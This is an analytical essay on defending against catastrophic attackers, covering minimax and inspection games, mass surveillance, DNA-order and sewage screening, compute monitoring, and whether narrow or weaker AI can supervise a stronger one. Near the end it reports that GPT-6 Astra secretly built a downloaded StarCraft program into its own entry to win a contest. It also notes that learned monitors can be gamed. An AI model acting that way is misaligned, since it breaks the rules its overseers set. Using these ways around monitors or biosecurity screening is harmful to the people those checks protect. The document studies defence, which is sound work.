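How fast attackers learn depends on how much a failure sets them back. A hacker whose attack fails may lose only a few minutes. If the police arrest the five people in the rented laboratory, those five will not get another chance soon, though others may learn from the trial. The defender also learns from failed attacks if it notices them.

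Libicki and colleagues expect many, but not all, defensive measures to provoke countermeasures. Attackers can learn to evade a tool that looks for suspicious network activity, but they find it harder to counter better configuration management, which keeps an organization's machines set up correctly. In the researchers' model of a ten-year contest, only one of the dozen best tools in the final year was open to countermeasures, and it had come onto the market that year. The result partly reflects the model's assumption that countermeasures make some tools less effective over time, but it suggests that a defender should prefer measures that still work after the attacker has studied them.

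Dan Guido (2014) challenged the defender's dilemma in *C2*, a message to a security mailing list, arguing that attackers have limited resources too. They cannot put equal effort into every way of breaking in and staying hidden, so they favour methods that work in many places. A defender that blocks those methods forces attackers to use more resources or settle for a worse method.

### A defender that nobody can out-guess

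Attackers can learn a fixed routine but cannot predict a truly random choice. Suppose a defender has one guard and two sites, worth 3 and 1. The attacker chooses a site without knowing where the guard is. If the guard is at that site, the attacker gets nothing. Otherwise, the attacker gains the site's value and the defender loses the same amount, which makes the game zero-sum.

If the guard always stands at the first site, the attacker goes to the second and gains 1. If the defender tosses a fair coin, the attacker goes to the first and gains 1.5 on average. The defender can do better. Let x be the probability of guarding the first site. An attack on that site gains 3(1 − x) on average, and an attack on the second gains x. These are equal when

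3 − 3x = x,

so x = 3/4, and the attacker expects 0.75 at either site. With any other value of x, one of the two attacks would gain more than 0.75. The defender therefore does best by guarding the first site three quarters of the time.

Knowing all of this, including the three-quarters, doesn't improve the attacker's result. Even an attacker far more intelligent than the defender can't work out where the guard is today, because the position is chosen at random. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options has a solution of this kind. The defender's strategy is called minimax because it minimizes the maximum expected loss. As in noughts and crosses, a stronger player gains no advantage over a weaker one who uses the right strategy, as long as both stay within the rules of the game.

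Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a related method in August 2007. The airport has six inbound roads and eight terminals, and the police had too few officers and dog teams to cover them all, according to Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport*. They had been alternating their checkpoints in a pattern that an observer could learn.

In *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009) describe ARMOR, the program that took over the scheduling. ARMOR assumes that attackers will watch the police long enough to learn the odds of meeting a patrol at each place, then choose the target that suits them best. It calculates the patrol odds that give the police the best result against such attackers, giving more weight to more valuable targets and allowing for different kinds of attacker, such as smugglers and well-funded terrorists.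 It then draws the schedule at random from those odds, though officers can override it if they have information the program lacks.

In simulations, three dog teams that followed ARMOR's odds did better than six that were equally likely to visit any terminal. On the Friday schedule, police scored 1.37 with three teams under ARMOR and −1.47 with six under equal odds. Pita and colleagues scored both methods with the payoffs that ARMOR was designed to maximize, so the comparison depends on how accurate those payoffs are. In the field, police made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring weapons into the airport by car. Nobody knows how many of those people the old routine would have caught. Still, a narrow program that cannot plan an attack can prevent a very clever attacker from exploiting the patrol schedule.

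### Spending a few inspections well

Some defenders can check a suspect only a few times. Game theorists study this problem through inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to verify that another party is obeying rules it would like to break. According to von Stengel (2014), researchers have applied these games to arms control, tax audits and fare evasion. Von Stengel's paper generalizes a game by the mathematician Melvin Dresher, in which the inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods.

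In the simplest nontrivial case, the inspector can make one inspection in two months. The inspectee can break the rules once, gaining 1 if it succeeds and losing 1 if the inspector catches it, and it gets 0 if it obeys. It sees whether the inspector comes in the first month, so it knows whether the second month is safe.

Let x be the probability that the inspector comes in the first month. Breaking the rules that month is worth (1 − x) − x = 1 − 2x to the inspectee on average. Waiting is worth x, because the inspectee can cheat safely in the second month if the inspection has been used, and will obey the rules if it hasn't. These values are equal when x = 1/3. The inspector should therefore come in the first month only a third of the time, because an unused inspection deters cheating in the second.

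If the inspector announces a slightly better than one-in-three chance of inspecting early and sticks to it, the inspectee does better to wait, and it obeys the rules as long as the inspection is still to come. Von Stengel finds that in the larger game, too, an inspector who commits to a strategy can get the inspectee to obey the rules while inspections remain. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership. But in the two-month game the inspectee still cheats safely about a third of the time, after an early inspection. That may be tolerable for a tax office, but not for a defender trying to stop the release of a pathogen.

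### What the guarantee leaves out

The best result a defender can guarantee may still be a heavy loss. With one guard and 100 equally valuable sites, an attacker will succeed 99 per cent of the time even if the defender plays perfectly. In the two-site game, the average loss of 0.75 understates the danger if losing the first site would end civilization. An attack on that site succeeds a quarter of the time, so the chance that at least one of 20 such attacks succeeds is about 99.7 per cent.

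The guarantee also covers only the moves in the model. Suppose there is a third site, also worth 3, that the defender has overlooked. A defender who knew about it would guard each of the two valuable sites half the time and leave the small one open, holding the attacker's expected gain to 1.5. If the defender doesn't know about it, an attacker who finds it gains 3 every time. The attacker might also make other moves outside the model, such as bribing the guard or stealing the schedule. In a rich domain, where nobody can list all the options, a more inventive attacker regains the advantage that randomization removed.

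Mistakes about values also cause trouble. Pita and colleagues say that ARMOR makes the best use of the available police only if its payoffs are accurate. They do not treat the contest as zero-sum, because an attacker may welcome the publicity even if caught. In the two-site game, a defender that has valued the sites correctly for itself can keep its average loss to 0.75 by guarding the first site three quarters of the time, whatever the attacker wants. The attacker's motives matter much more if the defender hopes that nobody will attack at all.

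### Deterrence by detection

According to Avenhaus (2004) in *Applications of Inspection Games*, an inspector's first aim is to deter illegal activity, and the second is to detect it as reliably and as early as possible. Deterrence can work even if detection is far from certain, because many people will not risk getting caught.

In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell apply this fact to cryptography. They consider several parties who want to compute something together, such as the result of an electronic vote, without revealing their private data. Earlier protocols mostly assumed either that everyone would follow the rules, though some might snoop, or that some would cheat in any way they could. Protocols that protected against unrestricted cheating were usually too slow to be practical. Aumann and Lindell proposed an attacker in between, the covert adversary, who is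 willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. They think this describes many companies and diplomats, for whom getting caught would be too embarrassing.

A protocol has a deterrence factor of ε if the honest parties catch any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. The probability is per attempt, because someone who cheats on only one occasion in a hundred can't be caught more often than that. Aumann and Lindell also require the protocol itself to detect the cheating. Otherwise, cheating might leave evidence that could be found in principle but that no honest party knew how to look for.

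In the basic protocol, one party prepares two encrypted versions of the computation and the other opens one at random to check it. If the first party has tampered with one version, the check exposes it half the time, so ε = 1/2. With ten versions, ε rises to 9/10. The protocol's weakest variant takes only about twice as much work as a protocol that assumes everyone follows the rules.

Whether a given ε deters someone depends on what they stand to gain and lose. Suppose a successful attack is worth G to the attacker and getting caught costs it L. The attack is worth trying if

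(1 − ε)G > εL,

so deterrence requires ε to be at least G/(G + L). If getting caught costs nine times what success is worth, a 10 per cent chance of detection is enough. If the two are equal, the defender needs 50 per cent. If the cost is only a hundredth of the gain, the defender needs about 99 per cent, and if there is no cost, any chance of success makes the attack worth trying.

The punishment an attacker can expect also depends on whether the defender can identify it. A sensor that detects a new pathogen in a city's air may reveal nothing about who released it. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) models a defender that sees an imperfect signal of who attacked it and wants to retaliate only against the guilty. If one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts towards it and away from the others, who then have less to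 fear and become more aggressive too. A defender that detects every attack might therefore still deter few attackers.

The apocalyptic residual is the group for whom L is close to zero, at least compared with G. Bostrom argues that a large population will always contain some such people, because any randomly chosen person has a small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction. He lists ideological hatred, revenge, delusions, extortion and simple curiosity as possible motives. Some of these people could be deterred. An extortionist wants to live to spend the money, and even the IRA, in its statement after Brighton, offered an end to war if Britain gave Ireland peace. But someone who wants civilization to end has no reason to accept an offer or fear a prison sentence.

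In the two-month inspection game, an inspectee with no fear of getting caught will attack in the second month even if the inspection hasn't happened yet. The inspector then does best to choose the month by tossing a coin, and the attack succeeds half the time instead of a third of the time.

Deterring everyone else still reduces the number of attempts, but this does little good if detection is poor. Suppose the threat of punishment persuades ten of the 20 groups to give up. With p at 5 per cent, the chance that at least one group escapes falls only from 99 to 88 per cent. With p at 20 per cent, it falls from 1.6 to 0.8 per cent.

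Aumann and Lindell say their guarantee does not rule out successful cheating. With ε at 9/10, up to a tenth of attempts may go undetected. That might be good enough for one of their examples, the election of a country club's president, where most candidates would rather lose than be exposed as cheats. Against people who don't care about exposure, the defender has to catch every attack early enough to stop it.

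## Watching everyone, or a few materials and machines

Since threats don't work on the apocalyptic residual, Bostrom considers what it would take to watch everybody all the time. He calls his imagined system the High-tech Panopticon, a name that recalls Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was looking at them.

Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones that point in several directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to remote computers, where AI software works out what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the recording to a monitoring station staffed day and night. An officer there can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, and can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Police may arrest a wearer who ignores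 repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, as they do in most indoor spaces.

The officers can see what an attacker is doing despite attempts to hide it, so they don't need to guess what the attacker will do next. In one variant, the software sends anonymized video to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities get the recording if at least ten of them think it deserves a closer look. These citizens could not design a pathogen, but they might find it suspicious that people who say they run a bakery own a centrifuge.

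However, cameras show what people do but not always why. If the five say they are developing a vaccine, the citizens and officers may not be able to tell that they are lying. The tags also monitor only people. If a rogue AI system rents computers and sends emails, the cameras will record no sign of it until a person carries out its instructions.

According to Bostrom, whether surveillance could stop an attack depends on how long the attack takes, how observable its steps are, and whether they differ from conduct nobody wants to forbid. In his "easy nukes" example, the glass, metal and battery have to be arranged in a particular way. A camera could see this and software could learn to recognise it, but the police might have only minutes to arrive. The five people in his rented-laboratory example need a year, which gives the police plenty of time, but their work looks like ordinary biology.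 Bostrom thinks a state making full use of today's technology could plausibly deal with a considerable share of such threats.

### What it would cost

Bostrom writes that the whole world could be under continuous watch for less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. The $140 is a condition, not an estimate of today's cost. Whether the total would be under 1 per cent depends on how one measures GDP.

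Economists can add up national outputs at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries and so gives a larger world total. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives both totals. World population was 7.8 billion in 2019, when the argument was published, according to Worldometer's *Global Real GDP*, and nearly 8.2 billion in mid-2024, according to UN Geneva's *Growing or shrinking* (2024). The table uses the mid-2024 figure for 2025.

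| Year | Cost at $140 each | Share of GDP at market rates | Share of GDP at purchasing power parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.09 trillion | 1.24% | 0.78% |
| 2025 | $1.15 trillion | 0.97% | 0.55% |

In 2019 the claim was true only at purchasing power parity. By 2025 it was barely true at market rates too, partly because inflation had raised GDP in dollars while the $140 stayed the same. Market rates are probably better for estimating the cost of cameras and chips, which sell at similar prices everywhere, while purchasing power parity is better for estimating the wages of local officers.

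Wages could be the larger problem. If the entire $140 went to officers earning $14,000 a year, it would pay for one officer per 100 people and leave nothing for the cameras, so software would have to do nearly all the watching. Bostrom argues that the system might still save money overall by preventing much ordinary crime and reducing spending on police, courts and prisons, but he doesn't estimate the saving.

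### False alarms

Software that does nearly all the watching has to be extraordinarily accurate. Suppose one person in a million is undeterrable, which is 8,200 people in a world of 8.2 billion. Software that flags all of them but also 0.1 per cent of harmless people would flag about 8.2 million harmless people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand would be dangerous.

Bostrom expects that after an "easy nukes" attack had ruined a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also mentions a policy of jailing anyone who, according to some set of unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city, which is roughly the same ratio. Someone flagged by the software in this example has only a 0.1 per cent chance of being a plotter. The false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.01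 per cent for the ratio to reach a hundred to one.

If officers made a second check and cleared 99 per cent of the harmless people the software flagged, the police would have about 82,000 harmless people to visit, or ten for every dangerous one. But officers can also clear dangerous people by mistake. If the software and the officers each miss 10 per cent of the dangerous people they see, 19 per cent get through, or about 1,560 of the 8,200.

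The false-positive rate also means little unless it specifies a period of time. If the software wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of people every day, it raises 8.2 million false alarms a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 170,000 officers, roughly the number of police officers in the United Kingdom. A world that could afford the cameras could afford those officers. An officer could see in ten minutes that a man with a battery is mending a torch, but nobody could establish in that time what a biology laboratory is for.

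Most of the 8,200 would not be preparing an attack at any given time, either. If one in a hundred of them attempted an attack in a given year, and the software wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people that year, it would raise 100,000 false alarms for each real plot.

Bostrom suggests milder policies in his notes. The authorities could keep people they only weakly suspect away from dangerous equipment instead of jailing them, or could require tags only for people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern". If the list had 8.2 million people, the tags would cost about $1.1 billion a year, compared with $1.1 trillion for tagging everyone. But the defender would then have to identify the attackers in advance, which universal surveillance was meant to avoid.

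### Objections to watching everyone

Bostrom himself warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views, and that people who thought everything they said was on the record might become bland and conventional. After presenting the idea in a TED talk, he told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and that the idea had "huge downsides" (*Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*). He claims only that a general ability to survive black balls would require surveillance of this kind.

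One compromise would be to build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom considers this because the Panopticon would take many years to build, and there might be only days to respond to a new threat. He concedes that a system on standby could fall into the wrong hands, a danger he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". As safeguards, he suggests running the system only if several independent parties consent, and showing each official only the information they legitimately need.

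Gaps in coverage are a more practical difficulty. Bostrom says that if one release of a pathogen could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to go without surveillance or something equally reliable. A country with 1 per cent of the world's people would contain about 82 of the 8,200 on average, and others could move there. The monitoring stations would be another weak point, since someone planning an attack might apply to work in one. For this reason, both software and people watch the officers in Bostrom's scheme.

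Surveillance might also create new attackers. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Harsher surveillance would push more people into the residual, which would seem to justify even harsher surveillance. If it radicalized one more person per million, the number of undeterrable people would double to 16,400.

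Ćirković supports this with a novel and with scholarship on totalitarian ideology, but we can't estimate the size of the effect from either. Even a small effect would matter, though, because the residual is already so small. He presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's and accepts that an unlucky world might still need something like the Panopticon.

The physicist Michael Nielsen is more hopeful. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he is surprised at how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and America's National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. He says Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen. He asks whether engineers and lawyers could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least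 as good as those people have now. Most existing systems operate with little outside oversight or competition, so he thinks they could easily be improved. He has not worked out a design, and the companies he mentions cannot arrest anyone.

### Watching less

Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to begin with narrower measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely. In biology, these include tracking key materials and equipment, monitoring scientists inside laboratories, and requiring suppliers to know their customers. He warns that these measures give only partial and perhaps temporary protection.

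Narrow measures produce far fewer false alarms. Suppose 100,000 people buy a certain machine, and an attack is impossible without it. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the buyers gives 100 false alarms, instead of the 8.2 million it would give if applied to everyone, and an expert could spend a week on each. This depends on the attack really being impossible without the machine, because an attacker who finds a substitute won't appear among the buyers.

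Rules also vary between countries. American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must assess employees with access to them, but Bostrom notes that bad actors can look for a country with laxer rules. He adds that these rules still focus on samples of microbes, although information and technology are increasingly the bigger concern.

### Sewage and DNA orders

A pathogen that infects people leaves genetic material in their waste. Public-health laboratories usually test sewage for particular viruses, so somebody has to decide in advance what to look for. Untargeted sequencing instead reads a sample of all the genetic material in the sewage. Software can then look for unfamiliar sequences that become more common week after week, or for a known virus joined to a sequence that doesn't belong there.

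Jeff Kaufman's *Detecting Genetically Engineered Viruses With Metagenomic Sequencing* (2024) describes a trial of the second method at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which develops early warning of pandemics. The software searched 35 billion pairs of sequence fragments from wastewater and raised 14 alerts. Staff quickly dismissed 13 of them. The other was a real engineered sequence derived from HIV, but it was already known and did not come from an attack. Kaufman's best guess was that a system costing about $1.5 million a year could detect an engineered virus before it had infected 0.2 per cent of the people whose sewage was sampled, if people shed it as they shed the Covid virus.

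This defence is cheap. Even a pathogen invented by a brilliant AI system would have to multiply in people, and the software checks for signs of that or of genetic engineering. But 0.2 per cent of a city of a million is 2,000 people, and the virus would already be spreading elsewhere. If infections doubled every three days, half the city would have caught it about 24 days later. Sequencing gives warning in time for masks, isolation and perhaps vaccines, but it cannot prevent the release. It would also be much harder to find a pathogen that people hardly shed into sewage.

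Screening DNA orders works at an earlier stage. Many biologists buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones and checks who the customer is. The comparison takes little intelligence, and most customers never notice it. Some have to explain why they want a gene from a dangerous microbe. Vaccine researchers, for example, often have a good reason.

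But an attacker needs only one careless supplier. In a test made public in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the order. Better software at one company would have made little difference, since the customer could have gone to another. A refusal is much more useful if the company also reports it, because each further order then gives the authorities another chance to notice.

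AI can also help an attacker change the signature. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) used AI design tools to rewrite 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins, into more than 70,000 variants that had different sequences but might work like the originals. Existing screening software missed many of these. After developers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The researchers worked only on computers, so nobody knows how many variants would have been harmful.

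This result gives some support to the parity claim within a single field. The old software failed because the attacker's tools could design proteins that it didn't recognise, and fixing it required people who understood the new tools. Those people did not need to be better than the attacker at anything else, and they had access to the same tools before anyone was known to have misused them.

### Chips and training runs

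Training a leading AI model takes a lot of computation, which leaves physical traces. Suppose a training run requires 10^26 arithmetic operations and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a reasonable figure for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022. The run would need about 7,900 chips for a year, or about 32,000 for three months. With their servers and cooling, 32,000 chips use around 45 megawatts. Very few companies can make such chips, so a regulator could in principle keep count of them from the factory onwards.

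Yonadav Shavit (2023) set out an early scheme for checking training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and an inspector would later rerun short stretches of it to check that they led from one snapshot to the next. The inspector could check a random sample of chips instead of all of them. If someone used 1 per cent of the registered chips for a secret run, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those chips.

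An inspector can do this without being able to build the model, because repeating a calculation is easier than inventing it. The scheme fails if the developer has unregistered chips or can tamper with the snapshots. Developers would also object to showing an inspector their data and methods.

Later proposals rely on several kinds of evidence at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) combines security features inside the chips, separate devices that monitor the chips from outside, and information from staff, including whistleblowers. A government that got past the hardware would still have to keep its engineers quiet. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that parts of this system do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to break them, and that the monitoring would need protection against abuse.

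The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed much stricter limits. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen chips would be far harder to spot than 32,000, since they would fit in a cupboard and use about as much power as a few homes on a cold day.

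### How a compute threshold decays

One reason to set limits this low is that a fixed threshold gets weaker every year. As researchers find more efficient training methods, a model of given capability needs fewer operations, and eventually a developer can train it well below the threshold. In 2023 an order from the Biden administration required American developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, a level no known model had then reached. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but California adopted the same figure in a law that year.

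If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that now needs C operations will need

C / g^t

after t years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is a factor of nearly three a year. Their range of five to 14 months corresponds to a factor of between about 1.8 and 5.3. The table starts from 10^26 operations and shows what happens at three and at six times a year. It also gives the number of H100 chips that could do the work in a year.

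| Years from now | Operations at 3x a year | Chips | Operations at 6x a year | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 7,900 | 10^26 | 7,900 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2,600 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,300 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 290 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 37 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 33 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1 |

At the faster rate, a training run that now needs a whole data centre will need only one chip after five years. Better chips would shorten that time. Even a rule covering every group of more than 16 H100s would miss a year-long run of this kind after about five and a half years at the slower rate, or three and a half at the faster one.

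A regulator can lower the threshold as efficiency improves, but each reduction brings in more harmless users. If a training run needs 7,900 chips, the regulator has only a few companies to watch, but if it needs one, the regulator has to watch anyone who owns a powerful computer, and narrow monitoring begins to resemble the Panopticon. The institute's draft treaty also restricts research into more efficient training, in order to slow this trend. That would keep chip monitoring practical for longer, but inspectors would then have to monitor researchers' ideas, which are much harder to detect than data centres.

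How much the decay matters depends on what the defender fears. A fixed threshold will continue to catch the largest training runs, so it suits a defender mainly worried about the most capable system in the world, but not one who fears that an AI system above some fixed level of capability will help five people make a pathogen. Those people may not have to train a model, because they could steal one or download one that its developer had released, and running a model takes far less computation than training it.

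### Machines that give off heat

Energy use is a detectable sign that is harder to eliminate with better technology. Nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas studied an extreme case in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000). He asked whether microscopic machines that consumed living things to make copies of themselves could consume the living world before anyone noticed. Nobody has built such a machine.

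He assumed that the machines would use about 100 million joules of energy for each kilogram of material they converted, nearly all of which would end up as heat. Faster growth would therefore release heat faster. A tonne of machines that doubled its mass in an hour would give off 28 megawatts on average. Doubling in a day would give off 1.2 megawatts, and doubling in 100 days would give off 12 kilowatts, about as much as five electric kettles.

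Slow growth would hide them only for a while. If they doubled every 100 days, the tonne would become a million tonnes after 20 doublings, or about five and a half years, and would give off 12 gigawatts. Freitas calculated that machines slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would need around 20 months to consume the living world. Faster ones would run hotter and be easier to detect. He recommended constant infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface by satellite, together with research into countermeasures.

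The satellites could detect the machines without the defender knowing how they worked, and even a clever designer could not prevent this unless the process itself needed much less energy. The defender would still have to act quickly, with countermeasures ready before the alarm, because a tonne of machines doubling every hour would become a million tonnes in 20 hours.

Freitas also described how a malicious designer might avoid the rapid growth that would give off detectable heat. The machines could spread out and multiply slowly until there were enough of them, then stop copying themselves and destroy whatever was nearby. The satellites could miss the first stage if the heat was spread thinly enough, and the second might be too fast to stop.

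### Who decides what to watch for

In each of these cases the sensor can be simple because somebody has already worked out what it should detect. Freitas knew that fast replication must produce heat, and Shavit knew that training needs chips. When a threat is new, someone must work out what traces it leaves before a sensor can be built, and this may take knowledge that no defender has.

Nielsen cites Admiral William Leahy, America's most senior military officer at the end of the Second World War, who said of the atomic bomb, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy. A defender who relied on him would have counted shipments of conventional explosive and ignored uranium. A Geiger counter is a simple device, but only someone who understood nuclear physics would have known to point one at a suspicious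 factory.

Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and a surface covered in grains of magnesium, each protected by a thin layer of oxide. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out ordinary flames. Yet a little oxygen and a strong spark would ignite the magnesium, which burns so hot that it takes oxygen from the carbon dioxide, and the fire could spread across the planet. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but his point doesn't depend on them. The inhabitants would not think to watch for sparks until they understood the chemistry, and by then anyone who shared their understanding could start the fire.

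Ćirković proposes to find such dangers early by mapping possible technologies and how they depend on one another, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. He compares the user of the map to a car mechanic, who can find a fault among thousands of parts without knowing every detail of each one. A defender could use even a rough map to decide which fields to study and which materials to track. The map would be least reliable for discoveries like the magnesium fire, which depend on facts that nobody has learned yet. Ćirković answers that experts have often called things impossible that became routine within decades, but this is also a reason to doubt anyone who says the map is complete.

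Drawing the map could be dangerous. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it. Taylor did list a few of the ingredients, and the physicist Peter Zimmerman later worked out a design. A public list of what the defender is watching would give attackers similar hints. Keeping the list secret would avoid this, but then suppliers wouldn't know what to report and outside scientists couldn't point out what is missing.

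The superiority claim is therefore more plausible for choosing what to watch than for the watching itself. Even to choose well, the defender only has to learn of a danger soon enough to put sensors in place, and it can do so from open research, specialists or a widely used AI system. If an attacker discovers the danger first and tells nobody, only a sensor that doesn't depend on knowing the particular attack can help. Sewage sequencing and infrared satellites come closest, because they detect growth or heat whatever the cause. Neither would detect a weapon like the one in "easy nukes", which gives off no unusual heat until it explodes.

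## Whether a weaker or narrower system can judge a stronger one

A sensor or a supplier's report can only alert the defender to something that deserves attention. Somebody still has to judge whether the five people in the rented laboratory are developing a vaccine or a weapon, and the AI system advising them may give them more expertise in biology than anyone on the defender's side has. LeCun thinks such a gap need not matter, because a machine built for one job will beat a more general one at that job.

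### A machine with only one job

LeCun made an early version of this argument on Facebook in February 2016, between tags that marked it as "not being really serious". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, reproduces the post. LeCun wrote that a $30 toy can beat you at chess, and that if somebody built a malevolent general AI, other people could build a narrow AI solely to destroy it. The narrow AI would put all its computing power into the fight, while the general AI would have to spend some on taking over the world. LeCun assumed, as he did again in 2019, that both would have about the same computing power.

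The post makes one argument about skill and another about divided effort. To illustrate the second, suppose the hostile machine uses 60 per cent of its computing power for its own projects and 40 per cent to defend itself. A defender with equal resources can put 2.5 times as much computing power into the fight. That advantage disappears if the hostile machine has 2.5 times as much computing power in total, or if it postpones its other projects and puts everything into destroying the defender first.

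Muehlhauser, a former executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, didn't answer either argument. He assumed the tags meant that LeCun was joking about the narrow machine, and replied only to LeCun's remarks about the risk. He said he knew of nobody who worried about malevolent AI, and that the worry was about systems that harm people incidentally while pursuing some other goal. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who pointed out that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the rest to extreme values, including ones that people care about.

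This reply raises a problem for the narrow machine, although Muehlhauser doesn't say so. A machine built to destroy hostile AI has to identify which AI is hostile, and a system with an innocent goal may look like all the others until it does damage.

In the 2019 thread, LeCun answered that people could use AI to supervise AI. He said that if engineers could build systems clever enough to foil human attempts to give them safe objectives, they could also build similarly powerful systems to set those objectives. He compared these supervising systems to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network. In such a network, one program, the generator, makes fakes, such as photographs of people who don't exist, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real photographs.

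Bengio replied in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that learned judges of this kind tend to be biased. If the discriminator stops learning while the generator continues, the generator settles on a single kind of output that the discriminator happens to accept. Engineers who train AI by trial and error have a similar problem with critics, programs that learn to estimate how well another program is doing. Because these estimates are biased, the engineers use them only to make training less erratic, not as the objective.

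This kind of bias is a bigger problem for a defender than for an engineer, because an attacker can search for the errors, as Bengio later said of guardrails. A detector that classifies 99.9 per cent of ordinary cases correctly may still misclassify most of the cases an attacker sends.

### Specialists and generalists

Chess is LeCun's best example. Players are rated in Elo points, and someone rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the best general-purpose language model tested, OpenAI's o3, reached a rating of about 758, far below a human master. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues found that none of 13 language models could beat Maia-1100, a chess program that plays like a human amateur.

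Newer models play chess better. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at the top of one leaderboard in April 2026 with a rating of 1869, though ratings from different leaderboards are hard to compare. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) tested the same model against Stockfish, a leading chess engine, with Stockfish limited to a strength of 2200 and Gemini choosing from a list of candidate moves. Under those conditions, Gemini was competitive over 20 games. At full strength, Stockfish beats every human player and runs on a phone.

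Princeton researchers connected the part of a chess engine that reads the board to a small generalist language model, which writes out a move and the reasons for it. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), the combined system was rated 2697 and the engine's network alone was rated 2987. At those ratings, the network would score about 84 per cent against the combined system. Without the network, the language model lost all 32 of its games and was rated 514, so the combined system's skill at chess came from the specialist network.

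However, a general system sometimes beats a specialized one. OpenAI prepared a model called o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It wrote 10,000 candidate solutions for each part of a problem and used a strategy designed by people to choose among them. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o3, which had no special preparation for the contest, later did better on the same six problems with only 1,000 candidates for each. o3 was the newer model, so the two did not have equal resources. But a defender can't count on equal resources either, and may have to use an older specialized system against a newer general one.

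A general-purpose AI can also use a specialist program. 24tv.ua's *GPT-6 Astra от OpenAI заставили играть в видеоигру* describes a contest in which AI models wrote programs to play the strategy game StarCraft. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had not gained an advantage during the day, so it downloaded one of the best StarCraft programs, which a human programmer had written in 2020, and built it into its own. It then gained an advantage, until spectators noticed and the organiser restored the earlier version.

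The main weakness of LeCun's argument is that the attacker chooses the field. A hostile machine that understands biology, finance and computer security can attack through any of them, so neutralizing it is not a single task. The defender could employ a specialist for each field, which would be easier than building one system superior at everything but would leave gaps in any field the defender had forgotten. A single specialist is enough only if every plan depends on one thing that somebody can cut off, such as the electricity to a data centre.

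### Checking and finding

A weaker judge can still be useful if checking an answer is easier than finding it. Anyone with a pencil can multiply 83 by 97 and get 8,051. Someone given only 8,051 and asked for its factors might divide it by each prime in turn, and would fail 22 times before reaching 83.

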